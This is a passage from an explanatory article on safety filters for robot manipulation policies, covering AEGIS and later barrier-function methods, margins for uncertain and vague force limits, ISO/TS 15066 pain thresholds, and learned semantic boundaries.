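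This comparison favours the newer method in two ways. English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS estimated them from camera images. Their episodes could also run longer, which may account for some of the additional successes. In one grocery task their episodes averaged 484 steps, while Hu and colleagues stopped theirs after 300.

Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, add route planning to a filter like AEGIS. If an obstacle blocks the predicted path, the software plans a route around its left or right side and back to the original path. The filter then prefers safe actions that follow this route. Compared with their own runs of AEGIS, avoidance rose from 64.69% to 69.06% and success from 62.81% to 65.00%. The share of episodes with both rose from 47.19% to 49.69%.

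With 320 episodes per method, each of these figures has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so the overall gains could be due to chance. The clearest gain was in the grocery tasks, where avoidance rose from 56.25% to 76.25%. In another group of tasks, the route-guided method did worse than AEGIS on all three measures.

In *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the robot's program, and separate software checks the whole route before the arm moves, rejecting any route that crosses the obstacle. The system also chooses a grasp on the side away from the obstacle. These additions raised avoidance from 34.4% to 91.9% and success from 50.0% to 81.2%, although the model's original instructions already prohibited touching the obstacle.

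### Protecting the whole arm

AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the elbow or an object in the gripper can still hit something. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) and *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) present filters that cover the whole arm and whatever it holds. Both groups also tested π0.5 alone and reran AEGIS on all 1,600 episodes. They define collisions differently, so the figures are comparable only within each group's test.

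| Test | Method | No collision | Task success | Both |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wilkinson and colleagues | No filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| | AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| | Whole-arm filter | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| Zhen and colleagues | No filter | 21.3% | 58.6% | 19.0% |
| | AEGIS | 70.9% | 62.3% | 51.1% |
| | Whole-arm filter | 97.4% | 60.1% | 59.4% |

In both tests, the whole-arm filter prevented many more collisions than AEGIS, but fewer tasks were completed with it. Whether this counts as a loss of performance depends on how a designer values a task completed with a collision. Without a filter, about two thirds of the successful runs in both tests included a collision, which a ranking by task success alone would not show. In one set of household tests in *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9% across policies, while the share of safe runs stayed between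 48.9% and 52.0%.

In the grocery tasks, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter lowered the success rate from 49.5% to 39.0%, but some of that loss was avoidable. Sometimes the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching, and sometimes the robot needed a long detour that the policy did not plan. Even so, the share of grocery episodes that succeeded without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%.

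Zhen and colleagues also measured the effect of an imprecise safe set. Their initial filter enclosed only the designated obstacle in an ellipsoid. When they also enclosed every other object that the task did not involve, collision-free episodes rose from 72.9% to 82.8%, but episodes with success and no collision fell from 55.6% to 46.3%. An ellipsoid around a box also covers empty space, which acts as an unnecessary margin, and in a crowded scene these margins can block the way to the target. The whole-arm filter used closer-fitting shapes and succeeded without collision in 59.4% of episodes, although it differed in other ways too.

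### What the guarantee assumes about perception

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the software identifies the right obstacle and both ellipsoids fully enclose the real objects. AEGIS does not ensure that these conditions hold, because it removes stray measurements by discarding the 20% of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which can cut off real parts such as a handle. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors of this kind, and some to the unprotected parts of the arm.

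Even with perfect information about positions, 17% of English and colleagues' episodes ended with a collision. They treated obstacles as spheres and ignored the rest of the arm. Zhen and colleagues' filter covers the arm, but it may relax the barrier condition when no action satisfies it. Their proof does not cover those steps or the moment of grasping, when the newly held object may already be too close to something else.

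The positions also have to stay up to date. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. With a filter that located the obstacle only at the start, the robot collided in 71% of these episodes, compared with 76% without a filter. Their own filter tracks every object and uses the model's internal attention to identify which one the robot is reaching for. It reduced the collision rate to 27%, with almost the same average task success as the unfiltered policy.

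## Margins around limits that are uncertain or vague

A robot that loses track of a moving obstacle still has an exact boundary to avoid, even if its estimate of that boundary is wrong. Similarly, a ceramic part breaks at a particular force, although engineers may not know which. Some prohibitions, such as a rule against shoving people, are *vague* because they have no exact boundary. A light touch on the arm clearly isn't a shove and knocking someone over clearly is, but there may be no exact force at which a push becomes a shove.

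A margin can account for uncertainty about the limit in the same way as any other error. Suppose destructive tests show that a type of ceramic part breaks at 120 newtons on average, with a standard deviation of 5 newtons, and the error in the force a robot applies to the parts has a standard deviation of 2 newtons. If both are normal and independent, the difference between the breaking force and the applied force has a standard deviation of √(5² + 2²), or 5.4 newtons. To keep the chance of breaking a new part at 0.1%, the robot must aim for 103.4 newtons, which is 16.6 below the average breaking force. If a scan could predict each part's breaking force with an error whose standard deviation was 1 newton, a margin of 6.9 newtons below the prediction would be enough.

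More data helps less with a vague limit, such as the force at which a push becomes a shove. A survey can show that 40% of people call a 60-newton push a shove, and a larger survey can make that percentage more precise, but neither can establish which group is right.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that vague words such as "shove" have exact boundaries, but that nobody can know where they are. According to his *margin-for-error principle*, someone can know that a push isn't a shove only if slightly harder pushes aren't shoves either, because people can't reliably tell such similar cases apart. If the boundary were at 70 newtons and judgement were reliable to within 5 newtons, nobody could know that a 67-newton push was acceptable, even though it would be. Even on this view, a cautious designer should stay away from the boundary. But the designer can't use the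 principle to calculate a numerical limit, because that would require knowing where the boundary is.

There is also no obvious point where the clear cases begin. In the same example, people can know that pushes up to 65 newtons are acceptable, but can know that they know this only up to 60, and so on. Philosophers call vagueness about the edge of the clear cases *higher-order vagueness*. A designer who insisted on certainty at every level would reach zero force after 14 rounds, so someone has to choose a number at some point.

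### Three ways to choose the number

A designer can *stipulate* an exact limit well inside the clear cases. If nobody calls a push below 50 newtons a shove, the limit might be 40, and all the earlier methods for calculating margins then apply. If the controller's errors stay below 5 newtons, it plans for at most 35. The 5 newtons cover control errors, so they can shrink when control improves. The 10 newtons between 40 and 50 cover doubt about what counts as a shove, which a better motor doesn't reduce. If the two amounts are recorded as a single 15-newton margin, someone could easily cut into those 10 newtons after improving only the control.

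Another method limits the share of judges who would call the act prohibited. Suppose the force at which a person starts to call a push a shove is normally distributed across judges, with a mean of 70 newtons and a standard deviation of 15. If at most 10% of judges may object, the limit is 70 − 1.28 × 15, or 50.8 newtons. This resembles a chance constraint, but the 10% is a share of people, not of time steps. If a robot always pushes with 50.8 newtons, the same 10% of judges will object to every push.

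The controller's errors need their own margin. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 newtons, aiming at 39.2 newtons keeps 99% of pushes below 50.8. A designer could instead require a 10% chance that a randomly chosen judge would object to a randomly chosen push. The variation among judges and the controller's errors then have a combined standard deviation of 15.8 newtons, and the robot may aim at 49.7. About 42% of its pushes would exceed 50.8 newtons, but the gentler pushes would keep the average probability of an objection at 10%. The result also depends on the size of the panel. If none of 20 judges objects to a push, up to 14% of the population might still object, at 95% confidence.

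The designer can also *learn a boundary function* from examples that people have labelled as permitted or prohibited, and use it as a filter's barrier function. The function can take many inputs, including images, so it suits acts that people recognise but can't define. However, its score has no natural unit. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 instead of zero gives a margin of 5 newtons where the score falls by 0.1 per newton, but 25 newtons where it falls by 0.02. Conformal calibration can choose the threshold from new labelled examples, but it measures errors against the labels. If the designer discards the examples that labellers disagree about, the training method, rather than anyone's judgement, determines where the boundary falls between the remaining ones.

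### How pain became a contact limit

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016, limits the force and pressure that a robot sharing a workplace with people may apply to each part of a worker's body. Setting these limits required deciding what they should prevent. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* measures two possible thresholds, the point where pressure starts to hurt and the point where a person can bear no more. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurers, the limit may be the onset of either pain or minor injury, such as swelling, depending on the risk of a collision.

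DGUV commissioned a study of pain thresholds at the University of Mainz, which it summarises in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The study tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 at 29 points on the body. A machine pressed a small plunger against each point with steadily rising force. The volunteers pressed a button when they began to feel pain, according to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015). DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) lists the resulting limits, which ISO/TS 15066 adopted. The table compares the measurements at two points with the limits for sustained contact. Pressures are peak values in newtons per square centimetre.

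| Point on the body | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chewing muscle, pressure | 34 | 66 | 182 | 110 |
| Chewing muscle, force | 9 N | 15 N | 26 N | 65 N |
| Index fingertip, pressure | 84 | 185 | 341 | 270 |
| Index fingertip, force | 35 N | 58 N | 102 N | 140 N |

The pressure limits are the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the volunteers had already reported pain at those pressures. The standard therefore uses something close to a share of judges, with a permitted share of 75%. Permitting only 10% would lower both pressure limits in the table by about 69%. The comparison with judges is imperfect because the volunteers reported their own sensations. Their thresholds differed partly because their bodies differ, not only because they use the word "pain" differently.

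With 100 volunteers, the share who would feel pain at the limit has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Testing more people would reduce that error but would not show whether 75% is the right share. The results also depend on who volunteers, because men and metalworkers had higher thresholds. DGUV warns that the results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

The volunteers had only 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements, and DGUV concludes that pain thresholds are a safe limit for healthy people. This supports stopping at each person's own threshold, but it is weaker evidence for a common limit at the third quartile, which is above most volunteers' thresholds.

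The force limits come instead from a review of 180 publications and are meant to keep any injury below the lowest grade of a standard injury scale. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, object that the specification's limits are preliminary and that no experiment on people had verified them. This criticism applies more to the force limits than to the pressure limits, which are based on data from the Mainz volunteers.

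The 2025 revision of ISO's main standard for robot installations, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 and drops the term "collaborative robot". Only a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, can now qualify as collaborative. An arm that is harmless when it holds a sponge may be dangerous when it holds a screwdriver. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the contact limits moved into the new standard unchanged. The limits are in an informative annex, which gives guidance, while the clause on limiting power and force is a requirement. Newer measurements exist, and DGUV expects the standards committees to consider them in the next revision.

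### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot that hits someone can't correct the force in time, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues derive the conversion by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. At the moment of greatest compression, both masses move at the same speed, and the kinetic energy they have lost is in the spring. If the robot's effective mass is M, the body part's is m and the spring's stiffness is k, then

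½ · Mm/(M + m) · v² = F²/(2k)

where v is the speed at impact and F the peak force. Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 3 kilograms hits a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. DGUV gives the hand a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and permits twice the sustained force in a brief impact, or 280 newtons. The robot may then move at up to 1.45 metres per second.

If the hand is 25% stiffer than the model assumes, the same speed produces a force of 313 newtons. A margin for this error would lower the speed to 1.29 metres per second. Behrens and Zimmermann point out that the stiffness values came from the same literature review as the force limits, and that neither was verified experimentally. Experiments can shrink this part of the margin because stiffness is measurable, but they can't determine how much pain is acceptable.

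### When one dimension is not enough

The Mainz figures show why the standard limits pressure as well as force. More than 90% of the volunteers felt pain at the chewing muscle before the force reached 30 newtons, less than half the force limit for the face. The plunger was small, so it concentrated the force. A robot with a similar tool could stay 30 newtons below the 65-newton limit and still hurt almost everyone, but the pressure limit would stop it earlier.

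*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes a similar result for impacts. Researchers struck 37 young men on the upper arm and thigh with two metal shapes, a wedge with a rounded edge and a broad cylinder. The wedge typically caused pain at a lower force. The researchers conclude that a single limit for each body part may not be enough for robots of different shapes.

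The force limit also depends on how long the contact lasts. Under ISO/TS 15066, a robot may press on a hand with up to 280 newtons for the first half second, but with only 140 after that. In the experiment with the two metal shapes, the force took on average between 28 and 41 milliseconds to peak. A squeeze that lasts 0.4 seconds has the same 280-newton limit as an impact about ten times shorter, although it may well hurt more.

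Suppose a robot plans to press on a hand with 270 newtons for 0.45 seconds, which leaves margins of 10 newtons and 0.05 seconds. If it lets go 0.1 seconds late, it exceeds the limit by 130 newtons. No reasonable force margin covers that error, so the robot needs a time margin that matches its possible delay.

Vague prohibitions often depend on context too. A steady push of 35 newtons for two seconds can bring a 70-kilogram person in a wheeled chair to a speed of 1 metre per second, ignoring friction. That may be welcome in a corridor but dangerous at the top of a staircase. A 40-newton limit permits it in both places. The designer could also limit force multiplied by duration, here 70 newton-seconds, but that limit would still have to depend on whether stairs are nearby. If the robot can't detect stairs, the designer has to choose a limit that would be acceptable beside them and use it everywhere.

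### Policies that crowd against the line

A policy that gains from pushing harder will stay close to the enforced limit, whichever method sets it. With a limit of 40 newtons and a margin of 5, pushes that would otherwise vary widely cluster near 35 newtons. Each may be acceptable alone, but twenty in a row could be the rough treatment the rule was meant to prevent. Judges who rated single pushes did not assess the series. A larger margin makes each push gentler, but a limit on repetition addresses the problem directly.

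A learned boundary can also be wrong much more often on the pushes a policy selects than on the pushes used to test it. Suppose a function wrongly permits 1% of the pushes in a test, and a policy compares 1,000 similar candidates and chooses the most rewarding one that the function permits. About ten of the candidates will be prohibited pushes that the function accepts. If harder pushes earn more, those ten are likely to be among the most rewarding, so the policy may choose one of them almost every time. Retraining the function on human labels of the policy's own choices would help, but the policy would then change again, as it does after a margin is recalibrated.

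People can also design right up to a limit. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the new standard for robots themselves puts a robot in Class I if its moving arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, its force is at most 50 newtons and its speed is at most 250 millimetres per second. All other robots are in Class II, whose safety functions must meet a stricter reliability level. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to set the maximum force at 50 newtons instead of 51, although the difference in danger is tiny. Any sharp limit treats some nearly identical cases differently, which is acceptable if people can apply the limit consistently and someone remains responsible for revising it.

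Choosing a limit requires a judgement about risk, and adding a margin does not replace that judgement. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, express risk as the rate of hazardous behaviour multiplied by three probabilities: that the behaviour leads to a critical event, that nobody can control the event, and that severe harm follows. If hazardous behaviour occurs once in 1,000 hours and the probabilities are 10%, 10% and 1%, severe harm occurs about once in 10 million hours. Designers usually take the criterion for acceptable risk from standards and regulations. Hess and colleagues add that nobody can write a complete specification for an open environment, so some situations will have no defined limit.

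### Boundaries from images and language

Some recent filters use learned models to decide what the robot must avoid. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke et al., 2024) uses a language model to infer *semantic constraints*, which depend on what objects are as well as where they are, such as a rule against moving a cup of water above a laptop. The software combines these rules with a three-dimensional map of the scene, and a barrier filter enforces them. A margin of a few centimetres around the space above the laptop can cover errors in the cup's position, but if the language model fails to produce the rule, the filter has no boundary to enlarge. AEGIS has a similar gap because Hu and colleagues instruct its vision-language model to name only the most critical obstacle.

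*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses failures that people can recognise in an image but would struggle to write as a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag. The robot learns a *world model*, which compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how actions change it. A classifier trained on labelled examples marks the latent states that count as failures. A reachability-based filter then works on these latent states instead of positions and speeds.

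This accounts for delayed effects, which a classifier of the current image would miss. A bag may look safe although it has already tilted too far for any action to prevent a spill. But the calculation relies on a learned classifier, which may misjudge a failure, and a learned world model, which may leave out a detail that matters, such as how full the bag is. If two real situations have the same latent state and only one leads to a spill, no threshold on the classifier's score can separate them. A margin in latent space also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of centimetres or grams.

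The attention-guided filter of Park and colleagues separates the object a robot is supposed to touch from everything else. At each step, the software adds up the attention the robot's model has recently given each object and divides the total by the object's area in the image, which keeps large objects from scoring higher merely because of their size. The object with the highest score becomes the target if it leads the runner-up by a set amount. Otherwise the filter treats every object as an obstacle, including the one the robot needs. The required lead is a margin on the classification. Raising it makes the filter less likely to exempt the wrong object but more likely to treat the right one as an obstacle.

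Park and colleagues chose the lead by experiment. In scenes with a stationary obstacle, the robot still collided in 27% of episodes on average with their attention-guided filter, compared with 21% with a simpler filter that received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator. The attention-guided filter's collision rate ranged from 6.5% to 45.5% across groups of tasks. It did worst relative to the simpler filter in the longest tasks with the obstacle in the robot's path, where the robot collided in 39.5% of episodes, compared with 14% with the simpler filter. It also completed fewer of those tasks, 35% compared with 48%.

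These figures don't isolate errors in choosing the target, because the attention-guided filter also had to locate and track every object from camera images, and both filters protected only the gripper. In Ravula and Ramesh's tests, 11.8% of plans collided even at the strictest setting, but they could check the learned barrier against exact geometry, which nobody could do for a learned boundary for shoves.
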